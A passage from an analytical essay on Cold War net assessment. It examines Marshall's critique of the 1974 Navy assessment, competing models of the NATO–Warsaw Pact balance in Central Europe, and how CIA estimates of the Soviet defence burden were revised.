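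This first assessment was not an obvious way to calm fears of Soviet power, because it set out to find an American weakness. A finding that Soviet forces cost little would have added to the alarm. The same interest in costs later led Marshall to ask how much of a burden those forces placed on the Soviet economy, a line of inquiry that suggested less cause for alarm.

### The Navy's assessment, 1974

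The clearest surviving example of Marshall judging someone else's net assessment is his memo of 7 February 1974 to Rear Admiral Harry Train, who had compared the American and Soviet navies. In *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, Marshall (1974) called the message of Train's assessment "essentially correct" but its measures "still rather crude". He warned that anyone moderately sophisticated could attack and partly discredit the measures.

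| What the Navy's assessment did | Marshall's objection | Likely effect on the apparent Soviet threat |
|---|---|---|
| Used a war fought only at sea | It left out allies and aircraft based on land | Too high |
| Compared anti-submarine forces platform by platform | American forces were better in quality | Too high |
| Suggested that the Soviets could outbuild the United States | From 1968 to 1972 the United States built 1,513,000 tons of naval ships and the Soviet Union 511,000 | Too high |
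| Showed only relative trends | A relative American decline did not mean that the Soviets had reached parity | Too high, if readers inferred parity |
| Compared offensive platforms one for one | It equated carriers with missile ships and omitted submarines with anti-ship torpedoes | Unclear |
| Relied on the new Harpoon anti-ship missile to reverse the balance | It trusted one weapon and assumed that the Soviets would not respond | Too low |

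Marshall spent the longest on the idea of a war confined to the sea. He asked how such a war would start, what would keep it from spreading to land, and whether the United States would not have to withdraw its troops from Europe anyway if the Soviets sank every American carrier. He suspected that the idea came from 1960s analysis, which considered only naval responses to naval threats. He wrote that it "maximizes the threat" while leaving the Navy to meet that threat alone, yet American fighters in Iceland and Norway could shoot down Soviet bombers before they came within range of the ships.

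The scenario also pointed toward the wrong purchases. In a war at sea, the American fleet would do well against surface ships but lose vessels to submarines, so the Navy would seem to need more anti-submarine forces. Marshall thought the politically plausible wars included a short war in Europe, a clash in the eastern Mediterranean and a limited war in the Persian Gulf. For those, he wrote, the Navy needed more numerous and flexible offensive forces.

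Marshall was just as critical of vague American goals. Officers spoke of "sea control" without saying which seas they meant to control or why. The United States could not expect to control the Barents Sea at the start of a war, and Marshall thought that trying would probably be a mistake. But he also doubted that equality with the Soviet navy would be enough, because the American navy had to keep the seas open, while the Soviet navy had the easier task of disrupting their use.

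Marshall criticized worst-case reasoning in a footnote. He observed that people who want to base the size of forces on what an adversary can do usually credit that adversary with abilities it lacks, such as perfect intelligence or a perfectly unified leadership. They treat capabilities as hard facts about hardware, but unreliable equipment and bureaucratic friction limit what the hardware can achieve.

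The exchange is evidence against the premise that including one's own side is enough to correct an estimate. Train's assessment included American ships, but on Marshall's account it still overstated the Soviet threat in several places, partly because it counted only one service as the American side. An outside reader corrected it by asking what the comparison had left out. Marshall did not explain how he knew the assessment's message was right when the measures behind it were so weak. He may have had good grounds, but a reader without his experience would have had to take his word for it.

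### When one's own side is hard to count

A net comparison addresses a better question than a threat assessment does, but it can easily be less certain, because estimating a second side adds a second source of error. Suppose the figure for Soviet forces has a typical error of 30% and the figure for American forces has one of 20%. If the errors are independent, the ratio between the two figures has a typical error of about 36%, the square root of 0.3² plus 0.2². Errors cancel only when they affect both figures in the same proportion, as when an analyst counts every division at full strength and both armies are really at 80%.

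The American figures were often poor, partly because the services guarded them. According to Skypek, Stephen Rosen, who had worked in Marshall's office, also found much of the Pentagon's own information imprecise or out of date. Cohen answered that much of what an assessor needs is public. That is probably true of budgets, purchases and the size of forces. Public information is less helpful on readiness, which is the hardest subject for outsiders to assess and the one on which a service has the most to hide.

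A more basic objection is that the method leaves too much to the assessor. Marshall compared writing a net assessment to writing a doctoral dissertation, and Watts, who served two tours in the office, recalls that Marshall's refusal to explain how to do it frustrated many of the staff. Even the office's own products differed widely. In the edition of the 1992 assessment that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) later published, Marshall explained that it had drawn on many panels and very little classified information, unlike the office's other work. With so much freedom, one assessor might compare two navies by number of ships and another by tonnage, and they could disagree about which was ahead, leaving a defense secretary with no way to decide between them using the method itself.

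Watts accepts that choosing a measure always involves some subjective judgment, but rightly argues that every other kind of analysis does too. A systems analyst, though, at least leaves a calculation that a critic can rerun with different numbers.

Bracken defends net assessment as a practice, like managing a business, with skills that people can learn and improve. He compares it to Wall Street, where everyone sees much the same data and some investors still do better than others. But skill is harder to judge in net assessment. Investors' returns eventually show who was good, while most net assessments stay secret and a military balance may never be tested in war.

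He is more persuasive when he argues that governments often go wrong by making no estimate at all. He recalls a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which the strategist Herman Kahn said his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn explained that he had assigned two junior people to the question for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. An assessor who is free to choose questions can study a neglected one like this, even if the first answer is rough.

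When two assessors disagree, they can at least check whether it is because they used different measures. Marshall suggested a first step when he wrote to Train. Instead of counting ships, the Navy could plot how many tons of explosives each fleet could deliver at each distance from its ships and aircraft. The curves would drop sharply where a missile ran out of range and slope more gently for carrier aircraft, which can carry fewer bombs and more fuel to fly farther. A conclusion that held for both the curves and the ship counts would deserve more confidence than one that held for only one of them.

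## Interaction: the balance of forces in Central Europe

Many of Marshall's objections to the Navy's 1974 assessment concerned interaction, such as how a war at sea would start and spread. The case for net assessment depends on the assumption that such questions make a rival look less dangerous, because a force that is frightening on paper still has to advance against an opponent who fights back. Central Europe is a good place to test that assumption because analysts spent thirty years working out how an attack on NATO by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, might go, and many of them published their reasoning.

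### Recounting 175 divisions

In the early 1960s Western officials commonly credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, far more than NATO could field. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon, explain in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) why its analysts came to doubt the comparison. The US Army needed about a million soldiers to field 16 divisions, or roughly 60,000 per division, counting everyone in schools, depots and headquarters. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers, or some 11,400 for each of its 175 divisions. Unless the Soviets were five times as efficient at turning soldiers into divisions, a Soviet division was not equivalent to an American one.

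A Soviet division had fewer men than an American one and much less support behind it. Many of the 175 Soviet divisions were cadre divisions, which had officers and some equipment but would need reservists to fill most of their places. If, for illustration, half the divisions were cadres and a full Soviet division had half the fighting power of an American one, the Soviet force without its cadre divisions would equal about 44 American divisions. Some of those would be too far away to fight in Europe. Enthoven and Smith report that when analysts compared combat troops, equipment and costs, they found the two alliances roughly equal on the ground.

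The analysts made this large correction by counting both sides by the same rule, without modelling how the forces would interact. They also worked for a secretary who wanted NATO to rely less on early use of nuclear weapons, and rough equality made that policy look affordable. A cadre division still has some value, but it arrives late, so an assessor has to ask how many divisions each side would have on a given day of the war.

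### Scoring weapons and units

By the late 1980s NATO had the equivalent of about 34 divisions in place in Central Europe and the Warsaw Pact had 57, according to James Thomson's *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988). Thomson, a RAND analyst, considered divisions a poor unit of measurement because they varied so much. French divisions were far smaller than American or German ones. Counting tanks and guns avoids that problem, but an old tank then counts the same as a new one.

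In the 1970s the US Army tried to do better with a scoring system, which Watts describes. Analysts sorted ground weapons into nine categories and scored each weapon against a reference weapon in its category. For an armoured personnel carrier, the score was 30% firepower, 30% mobility, 15% survivability and 25% troop capacity. Panels of land warfare experts then agreed on a weight for each category. To calculate a unit's value, analysts multiplied the number of each type of weapon by its score and its category weight, then added the results.

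In a worked example from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), an American division's 300 tanks accounted for 34,122 of its 122,696 points, and its 2,295 rifles and machine guns for 10,089. One new M1 tank counted as much as 31 rifles. How highly the experts rated tanks therefore had a large effect on the comparison between the alliances, because Thomson put the Pact's advantage in Central Europe at 2.14 to 1 in tanks but only 1.2 to 1 in active soldiers.

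With each side's score expressed in American armoured divisions, NATO's 34 divisions became 27 and the Pact's 57 became 40. The Pact's advantage fell from about 1.7:1 to about 1.5:1. Weighting reduced the apparent threat, but by much less than the recount of the 1960s had.

Marshall's office used the same scores in a March 1978 European assessment, since declassified, and highlighted the trend. Watts reports that the ratio of Pact to NATO ground forces in Central Europe rose from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. NATO's total score grew by 42% over those years, while the Pact's grew by 69%. The 1965 ratio is also less favorable to NATO than Enthoven and Smith's estimate of rough equality, which shows how much assessments of the balance depended on the measure used.

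The scores covered only ground forces, and by the late 1970s both sides believed that NATO had a substantial edge in tactical air power. An assessment that relied on the scores alone would have made NATO look weaker than it was. In 1986 Marshall wrote that such measures were useful for understanding long-term trends but "clearly fail as predictors" of how opposing forces would fare in battle. Six years later Ed Vandiver, who directed the Army agency that had developed the system, told Marshall that nobody knew what the scores meant, because nobody had defined them precisely.

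### Lanchester's square law

To get from scores to a result, an analyst needs a theory of how forces destroy each other. The best-known theory came from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1914. He supposed that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If *R* and *B* are the numbers of Red and Blue units, and *ρ* and *β* are the rates at which one Red or one Blue unit destroys enemies, then

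dB/dt = −*ρR* and dR/dt = −*βB*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *βB* dB = *ρR* dR, so *βB*² − *ρR*² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. Numbers matter so much because each extra unit adds to its side's fire and gives the enemy another target.

If Red has 150 units and Blue has 100, the two sides are even when each Blue unit is 2.25 times as effective as each Red one, because 150² = 2.25 × 100² = 22,500. If Blue units are only 1.5 times as effective, Blue's strength is 15,000 against Red's 22,500, and Red wins with about 87 units left, the square root of the 7,500 difference.

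The law can make a threat look bigger as easily as smaller. If Red in the even match catches Blue's force in two halves, one after the other, each half has a strength of 2.25 × 50², or 5,625. Red beats both and still has 106 of its 150 units. NATO worried about this because its defence consisted of separate national corps side by side along the border. An attacker who concentrated on one corps might beat it before the others could help.

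Combining the law with weapon scores is also risky. Suppose a tank scores 2 because it destroys enemies twice as fast as the reference tank. Under Lanchester's law, 100 such tanks have twice the strength of 100 reference tanks. An analyst who enters them as 200 reference tanks gives them four times the strength, which is right only if they are also twice as hard to destroy. The Army's scores mixed firepower with survivability and other qualities, so it was hard to tell which calculation was correct.

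The law assumes that every unit is within range and fighting from the start, that no reinforcements come, that effectiveness never changes and that neither side retreats. It also leaves out terrain, surprise and command. Watts cites Robert McQuie's 1987 study of 80 defeats in the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half the failed attacks ended before the attacker had lost 4% of its force, and half the failed defences ended before the defender had lost 8%. Where McQuie could identify the main reason for giving up, it was enemy manoeuvre in 64% of cases and losses from enemy fire in only 12%.

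In 1993 McQuie looked at force ratios in 571 battles going back to 1600. When attackers outnumbered defenders by between 3.5 and 4 to 1, the defence succeeded 36% of the time. When the defenders had the larger force, the defence succeeded only 45% of the time. These data show that a force ratio alone is a poor predictor of outcomes, but Watts goes too far in concluding that force ratios very rarely drive them. Commanders choose when to attack, and one who attacks with the smaller force usually has some other reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops, so the battles that took place will understate how much numbers matter.

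### Why space mattered

Analysts of the European balance often relied on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. The Soviet military theorist A. A. Sidorenko, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe*, similarly concluded from the Second World War that an attacker needs 3 to 5 times the defender's infantry and 6 to 8 times its artillery. The three-to-one rule is hard to reconcile with Lanchester's law, which implies that if a defender can just hold at 3 to 1, each defending unit must be nine times as effective as each attacking one.

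An attacker with less than a 1.5 to 1 advantage across the whole theatre can still reach 3 to 1 in one sector, as Stephen Biddle showed in a 1988 article that Thomson cites. Many analysts also assumed that it could not. If the front is divided into nine sectors, each with one unit of defending force, an attacker with a 1.25 to 1 advantage has 11.25 units. It can put 3 into one sector and still have 8.25 for the other eight, slightly more than the defender has there. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with 1.5 to 1 can reach 3 to 1 in two sectors while at least matching the defender elsewhere, and an attacker with 1.85 to 1 can do so in three. The trend that Marshall's office reported in 1978 could therefore have mattered a good deal.

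The best reassuring argument was that an attacker can fit only so many divisions into a sector, because they need roads and room to move. Thomson gives illustrative figures of one division per 12.5 km for the attacker and one per 25 km for a solid defence. If those figures are right, the attacker can never get more than 2 to 1 against an intact line, however many divisions it has waiting behind. Interaction reduces the threat in this case because much of the larger army cannot fight at once.

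But the defender has to keep the line intact. West Germany's eastern frontier was 650 to 750 km long, so holding it at one division per 25 km took 26 to 30 divisions. By the Army's scores NATO had 27, which was just about enough to cover the front and left almost nothing to replace losses or block a breakthrough. Thomson found that in RAND's simulations NATO's defense collapsed when its commander ran short of reserves and had to thin the front. When he kept some reserves, the Pact might push his forces back but did not seriously penetrate them.

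### Three reassuring assessments

In the 1980s three American scholars argued that NATO could probably hold. They used different methods.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, asked in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982) whether the Pact could win by blitzkrieg, a fast armoured breakthrough deep into the defender's rear. He relied mainly on space, terrain and the 3 to 1 rule. He thought NATO would almost immediately notice the Pact mobilising and mobilise soon after. Forests, rivers and cities would then channel the attack into places NATO could defend. He concluded that the Soviets would find it very hard to overrun NATO quickly and would probably face a long war of attrition.

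Barry Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, argued that NATO needed a careful assessment of the balance before it could choose sensibly among improvements to its forces. He built a model of attrition in which a successful attack also lengthens the front. If the Pact pushed a bulge 50 km wide and 25 km deep into the line, NATO would have to defend another 50 km of front along the bulge's sides, which would take two more divisions. Posen thought that, on reasonable assumptions, NATO would not run out of troops for the growing front before the attackers exhausted themselves.

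Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution rejected Lanchester's equations, partly because a defender in them gains nothing by retreating. In his model, each side has a limit to the losses it will accept. A defender whose losses pass the limit gives up ground to save troops, and an attacker adjusts the pace of its attack. Like Mearsheimer, Epstein found that NATO had a good chance of stopping an invasion, but he did not accept the 3 to 1 rule that Mearsheimer relied on.

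Their optimism was less unusual in government than the public debate suggested. In an August 1976 briefing, the CIA (1976) judged that NATO could mount a "stout" conventional defence and prevent the Soviets from quickly seizing much territory. It thought the main deterrent was the risk of nuclear war. Less than two years later, Marshall's office was reporting an adverse trend. The two judgments are compatible, since a defence can be good enough and still be getting worse, but in this case the net assessors' judgment was the more worrying.

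### Cohen's objection

Cohen, Marshall's former assistant, criticised all three scholars in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988). He thought they had simplified the war to fit their methods. Skypek uses the article to illustrate how relying too much on the size and layout of forces can produce a flawed assessment. Cohen wanted assessors to treat political and military decisions together. Any of NATO's 16 governments might hesitate in a crisis, and a Soviet planner would try to make them hesitate. An assessor who assumes that all of NATO has mobilised before the war starts therefore ignores one of the attacker's best chances.

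Bureaucratic friction would slow the Soviet army, but it would also slow NATO, which had more governments to consult. Comparing both sides in this way is a fair use of the net assessment tradition, and here it counted against the more reassuring estimates.

Mearsheimer and Posen defended their work in the same journal in the spring of 1989, and Cohen answered them at length. An important strength of the scholars' explicit models was that outsiders could check them. Thomson, who also disagreed with the optimists, traced much of the optimism in a 1988 article by Posen to one assumption. Posen had increased the strength of NATO's units by 50% to allow for their larger support organisation. This added about 13 divisions to NATO's 27, turning a Pact lead of 1.5 to 1 into equality at 40 divisions each.

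Posen made the adjustment because NATO had far more soldiers per tank than the Pact did, and those soldiers were presumably useful. Thomson agreed that the point was important but suggested other explanations. The Pact might have planned to draft civilian trucks and drivers when war came, or an attacker might need less support because it chooses where to fight. Readers could assess the 50% figure for themselves, which is much harder to do with a judgment like Cohen's that an alliance would probably hesitate, even if that judgment is sound.

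| Analyst | Main method | Assumption that mattered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Force ratios, space and terrain | NATO mobilises soon after the Pact | A quick Soviet victory is unlikely |
| Posen | Attrition along a lengthening front | NATO's support forces add to its strength | NATO can probably hold |
| Epstein | Attrition with retreat and changes of pace | Each side limits the losses it accepts | NATO can probably hold |
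| Cohen | Political and military judgment | Allies may hesitate and the attacker exploits it | The optimists are overconfident |
| Thomson | Detailed simulation | The Pact's allies fight and its reserves arrive | NATO probably loses |

### Warning and readiness

Thomson argued that the disagreement came more from the inputs analysts chose than from their models. RAND tested this by varying the inputs to its own simulation. Changing combat details, such as rates of advance, affected how badly NATO lost but seldom whether it lost. Changing assumptions about warning time, readiness and which countries took part could reverse the result.

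Analysts described warning with two numbers. In a "10/5" scenario, the Pact prepares for ten days before attacking and NATO for the last five. The gap mattered because the Pact could move most of its forces into position in one to two weeks, by Thomson's estimate. Most NATO troops already in Central Europe needed less than a week, but American soldiers flying in to use stored equipment might take three weeks, and units coming by sea longer.

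Readiness was an even bigger source of disagreement. Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe were at full strength, but most of those in the western Soviet Union were not. Category II divisions had to call up as much as half their soldiers, and Category III divisions had to call up most of them. Analysts treated these reservists in quite different ways:

- Some ignored their lack of training and sent them forward within days. On that assumption NATO lost badly in most of RAND's simulations.
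- Posen held them back until they were fully trained, which he put at 30 days for Category II and 60 for Category III. NATO's line then held.
- Thomson sent them forward once they reached 70% of full training and reduced their fighting power to match. NATO was still at a disadvantage in a 10/5 scenario.

Thomson's middle approach seems the most sensible, because a Soviet general is unlikely to have left whole divisions at home to finish training during an invasion. But Thomson chose the 70% threshold himself, and he admitted that it was simply a compromise between the other two approaches.

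Thomson also made the deliberately cautious assumption that Moscow's East European allies would fight, reasoning that the Soviets would not attack unless they could count on them. These allies supplied 31 of the Pact's 57 divisions in Central Europe, and Soviet supplies had to cross Poland, where the government had imposed martial law in 1981. In the simulations NATO generally succeeded if the East Europeans stayed out or fought poorly. Thomson assumed that every NATO ally would fight too, because an official assessment that named unreliable allies would cause a row. This second assumption favored NATO, whereas the first favored the Pact. He stated both, so his readers could tell that his forecast of defeat was conditional.

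Soviet planning rules gave one reason to expect a longer warning. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) calculated in a study since released that the rules called for 75 to 90 divisions in the western theatre. The Pact had 57 in place in Thomson's count, so commanders who followed the rules would have had to bring up at least 18 more before or soon after attacking. Western intelligence would have had a good chance of seeing trains full of tanks crossing Poland, though governments might not have acted on the sighting.

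### Evidence from the archives

No war took place, so nobody can say for certain whether NATO would have held. But researchers can check some of the assumptions against archives opened since then.

British files weaken the optimists' case. In *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, Mearsheimer placed four divisions in the front line of the British sector. Kenton White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, found that only two were to hold the line. A third was a mobile reserve, and the fourth, made up mostly of reservists, guarded the rear about 100 km back. Britain's chiefs of staff told the government in 1981 that its army in Germany could not sustain conventional fighting for more than four days. In 1980, officials expected stocks for the Rapier anti-aircraft missile to last only two days at intensive rates of use. Such an army could hardly have fought the long war of attrition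 that Mearsheimer expected.

The files also cast doubt on his assumption about warning. In a 1977 assessment, British intelligence judged that NATO might get as little as a week's firm warning, or 48 hours if the Soviets gave up some preparation to achieve surprise. During the 1983 war scare, Soviet air units had stood down from routine flying for nearly a week before the West noticed armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to a later American inquiry that White quotes.

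White's evidence has its own limits. He checked NATO's side against secret files but took much of his picture of the Pact from NATO and British intelligence of the time, which anyone studying threat inflation has to question. The chiefs of staff were also fighting budget cuts, so they had a reason to stress shortages. Britain was also a minor contributor. West Germany and the United States supplied well over half of NATO's 34 divisions, and the British figures don't cover those divisions' ammunition.

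White is more convincing on space. He points out that in 1991 an American division broke through Iraqi defences on a front of only 6 km, while each forward British division in Germany had to hold 30 to 35 km. An attacker that packed its divisions that tightly could have reached a ratio of 5 to 1, well above the limit of 2 to 1 that Thomson's illustrative figures imply. But the Iraqis had already been bombed for weeks, and an attacker so concentrated in Germany would have been an excellent target for NATO aircraft or nuclear weapons.

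Warsaw Pact records show that the pessimists were right that its doctrine called for a fast offensive by forward units kept ready to move. The East German army's documents, which passed to the united Germany in 1990, show that it rehearsed offensives into Western Europe and always kept 85% of its soldiers on duty so that it could move quickly. A Czechoslovak war plan from 1964, which historians found in Prague, had troops reaching Lyon in about nine days. The plans described the offensive as a response to a Western attack, and these records don't prove that Soviet leaders wanted a war.

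The same plan included large numbers of nuclear strikes from the start, whereas Thomson and the scholars of the 1980s modelled a purely conventional war. Soviet planners took the possibility of a conventional war more seriously by then, but for a good part of the Cold War their side had been preparing for a nuclear one.

The basic Western count of Soviet weapons also held up fairly well. In November 1988 NATO estimated that the Pact had 51,500 tanks in Europe, and in January 1989 the Pact announced that it had 59,470. The two sides disagreed more about NATO's own tanks, which NATO put at 16,424 and the Pact at 30,690. They used different definitions, especially for light tanks and tanks in storage. The Pact's advantage was 3.1 to 1 by NATO's figures and 1.9 to 1 by its own, and nearly all the difference came from the counts of NATO's tanks.

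The optimists may still have been right that the Soviet Union's allies were the Pact's weakest point. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the alliance dissolved in 1991. But the governments fell in peacetime, after Moscow had made clear that it would not rescue them, so their collapse is only weak evidence of how Polish or Czechoslovak soldiers would have behaved under Soviet command in a war.

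Cohen and Thomson were somewhat closer to right on the narrower questions that archives can answer. NATO was less ready than the reassuring models assumed, and the Pact's forward units were about as ready as the pessimists feared. Marshall's office had made the more modest claim in 1978 that the trend in ground forces was running against NATO, and these records don't contradict it.

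## Costs and weaknesses: what Soviet forces took from the Soviet economy

The Soviet Union had to pay for the Warsaw Pact's divisions out of an economy about half the size of America's. Counting those costs ought to reduce exaggerated fears, because money spent on tanks was not available for missiles or steel mills.

In the early Cold War, economic analysis sometimes served as a check on worst-case estimates of the Soviet threat. The CIA veteran James Noren recalls in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that agency economists challenged the number of fighters and missiles in a national estimate of communist air defences. They argued that building that many would slow Soviet heavy industry and require far more electronics factories than anyone expected. In the 1960s the Pentagon used CIA cost figures to test proposals for defending American cities against nuclear attack. For each extra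 dollar the Soviets spent on attacking, the United States would have had to spend three to protect 70% of its industry, so the defences looked like a poor investment. Fears that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States eased when the CIA found that Soviet output had grown by only 2.5% in 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European governments on the finding.

The total cost of Soviet forces was harder to draw lessons from. Between 1975 and 1989, Western estimates of the Soviet defence burden (military spending as a share of national output) ranged from 6% to 25%, and people who accepted the same figure could draw opposite conclusions from it.

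### Pricing an army

The Soviet government published a single figure for defence spending each year, which the CIA dismissed as "patently false". The agency made its own estimate, using money because it is the only unit in which missiles, aircraft and soldiers can be added together, and because better equipment usually costs more.

Marshall explained the method, and what he thought was wrong with it, in a paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Analysts listed everything they could see the Soviet forces owning and doing in a given year, then estimated what each item would cost in the United States. For weapons, they used formulas that predicted an American manufacturer's price from the weapon's physical features and performance. For soldiers, they took each American service's average spending per person on pay, allowances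 and food, and applied it to the corresponding Soviet service.

That produced a total in dollars. To convert the hardware's dollar cost to roubles, analysts often multiplied it by a ratio reflecting how efficiently they thought Soviet industry made that type of equipment. Missing a submarine made both totals too low, whereas an error in the ratio affected only the rouble total.

The dollar total was for comparing the size of the two military efforts. The rouble total, divided by Soviet output in roubles, gave the burden. CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the same Soviet effort at about 8% of output in rouble prices and 11% in dollar prices. Marshall thought only the rouble share could reveal anything about the burden, since the point was to find out what Soviet society gave up. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* warned readers not to confuse burden with size. The Soviets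 could devote twice the American share of their resources to defence without spending twice as much.

### Why the two currencies disagree

Suppose country A has 2 million soldiers and 100 aircraft, and country B has 4 million soldiers and 50 aircraft of the same type. A pays $10,000 for a soldier and $200 million for an aircraft. B pays 1,000 roubles for a soldier and 300 million roubles for an aircraft.

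| | Country A | Country B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at A's prices | $40 billion | $50 billion | 125% |
| Cost at B's prices | 32 billion roubles | 19 billion roubles | 59% |

B spends a quarter more than A in dollars but only a little over half as much in roubles. Both calculations are correct. Each country buys more of what it can get cheaply, so its forces look expensive at the other country's prices. B's 2 million extra soldiers cost it only 2 billion roubles, but they would cost $20 billion at A's wages. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 86%, but this is a compromise and is no more accurate than either ratio.

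The economist Franklyn Holzman made this problem central to his criticism of the CIA's dollar figures. The Soviet Union had a very large army of badly paid conscripts, and pricing them at American wages made the Soviet effort look bigger than it would have in roubles. Yet officials tended to quote the dollar comparison as if it settled who was spending more. Holzman also argued that a fair comparison in roubles would have to price advanced American weapons that Soviet industry could make only at enormous cost, if at all. Suppose A's aircraft were so advanced that B would have to spend 600 million roubles to build each one, while B's own simpler aircraft still cost 300 million. A's forces would then cost 62 billion roubles, and B's share would fall to 31%.

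Marshall accepted that the Soviet Union would look bigger in dollars than in roubles. He considered a reliable rouble comparison impractical because Americans knew too little about Soviet prices. But he believed the CIA's dollar figure was too low. A recent intelligence review had found that analysts missed about 600,000 military personnel. Analysts had also underestimated how complex the newest Soviet weapons were. Forces on the Chinese border, far from their suppliers and in a harsh climate, probably cost at least 50 percent more than similar forces elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

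He also objected that the two sides were not counted by the same rule. The American defence budget included pensions and benefits for soldiers' families, while the CIA priced the much smaller Soviet benefits at their actual level. Suppose that in the example A also pays $5,000 per soldier in such benefits and B pays nothing. If analysts count the benefits only for A, the two countries spend $50 billion each. If they apply the same rule to both countries, B spends more than A: 125% as much if they leave the benefits out, and 140% as much if they include $5,000 for every soldier.

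Marshall was right about consistency, but including the benefits for both armies gives American wages even more influence over the result, which is what Holzman objected to. The two men were partly asking different questions. Marshall's preferred figure comes closer to what the United States would have to pay to field the Soviet force. Holzman wanted to know whether the Soviets were making the larger effort, which a comparison in one currency cannot show. In 1977 Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, called the dollar estimates "the best, single aggregated measure" of the two efforts. He may have been right that nothing better existed, but the estimates should not have been used alone, because a change of currency can move the result from 125% to 59%.

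### The revision of 1976

In 1975 the CIA still put the Soviet defence burden at 6–8% of output, but Marshall told the committee that 10–20% was more likely. His best evidence concerned shipbuilding. The CIA had estimated what a Soviet warship's hull and machinery would cost in dollars and converted the result into roubles. Planning data in open Soviet publications showed that the true rouble cost was more than double the CIA's estimate. Other new information suggested that total Soviet defence spending in several years had been about twice what the agency thought.

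He also listed costs that Soviet prices concealed. The state steered its best scientists into military work without paying them enough extra to reflect their higher quality. Factories that made both tanks and tractors reportedly divided overheads in proportion to labour costs, which understated the cost of weapons because making them took more machinery and less labour. The education ministry paid for 75,000 to 100,000 instructors who gave teenagers military training.

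The CIA came most of the way to Marshall's position in May 1976. Noren gives the old and new figures.

| | Estimate of 1975 | Estimate of May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Defence spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of output | under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90% of the increase came from better knowledge of Soviet prices. Only 2 or 3 billion roubles of the increase for 1975 reflected military activity the CIA had previously missed. The agency's view of Soviet strength and its dollar estimates hardly changed, but it had learned that the Soviet Union was paying far more for roughly the same forces than the agency had thought.

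The revision also helped explain what the CIA called the "GNP paradox". As CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes it, the two countries seemed to devote a similar share of output to defence, even though Soviet output was about half of America's and Soviet military programs were at least as large. That was possible only if Soviet arms factories were remarkably efficient compared with the rest of the economy. The new prices showed that analysts had overrated that efficiency.

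### Resolve or strain

A heavy military burden on the economy is evidence both that Soviet leaders value military power very highly and that they have less room to increase it. Both can be true of the past, but they lead to different forecasts. An analyst impressed by Soviet resolve will expect the forces to keep growing, while one impressed by the economic strain will expect growth to slow.

Intelligence officials had been making both arguments for years. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending at 20.4 billion roubles, or about $56 billion. According to the notes, the Soviets were spending roughly as much as the United States, excluding the cost of the Vietnam War, from an economy less than half as big. An audience would naturally take that comparison as a sign of Soviet determination. Two months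 later Richard Helms, the CIA's director, told Congress that neglecting investment was bound to damage Soviet growth eventually. In 1971 he added that economic trouble would not force the Soviets to give up particular military programs, since even slow growth in so large an economy produced a lot of extra output.

The 1976 revision caused what Noren calls "consternation" in the administration and Congress, although it revealed few new weapons. Some people took it as proof of Soviet resolve, and they had reason to, since Soviet leaders had chosen to carry a much heavier load than Americans had realised. But it also showed that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed. A national intelligence estimate that the State Department later published includes the argument that the Soviets saw their economic problems as serious but, in the international competition, "not debilitating".

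Marshall used both readings in the same letter to the committee. He asked how long each country could sustain the competition and which would find its burden too heavy, but he also wrote that new Soviet tanks and aircraft were much more capable than the ones they replaced, so nobody could still dismiss Soviet forces as large but second-rate. Readers could quote his point about weapons to argue for a bigger American budget, or his questions about the burden to argue for outlasting the Soviets or raising their costs. His analysis of costs made the Soviet military effort look harder to sustain, though the Soviet Union looked no less dangerous in 1975.

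Marshall was also unusually cautious about inferring political pressure from the percentage of the economy that went to the military. The Office of the Secretary of Defense paper points out that a cost to one Soviet official could be a benefit to another. Money that makers of consumer goods lost, for example, went to the ministries that built missiles. Pressure could also rise while the burden stayed level, if leaders came to want other things more. Brezhnev, for instance, had promised more meat, which obliged the Soviet Union to import grain. Marshall thought that calling the burden great or small would persuade nobody until somebody understood how Moscow settled these disputes. A burden of 15% does not force a government to do anything, so the same caution applies to his own hopes.

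### The slowdown that few wanted to hear about

Within a few years, the forecasts based on Soviet resolve and those based on economic strain could be tested. In April 1981 the CIA finished a survey drawing on more than 40 research projects and concluded that Soviet military spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s. A year later it expected spending to keep growing at its historical rate of 4–5% a year until at least 1985.

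In 1983 the CIA announced that Soviet spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976 and that growth in total defence spending had slowed substantially. An analyst who assumes 4.5% annual growth when spending is flat will overstate it by 36% after seven years. Even with flat spending, the Soviets were still adding new missiles and tanks every year. The finding did not prove that the economic burden had caused the slowdown, and the CIA also suggested technical delays and shortages of energy and raw materials as causes. Still, analysts who took the high burden of 1976 as a sign that spending would keep growing made the worse forecast.

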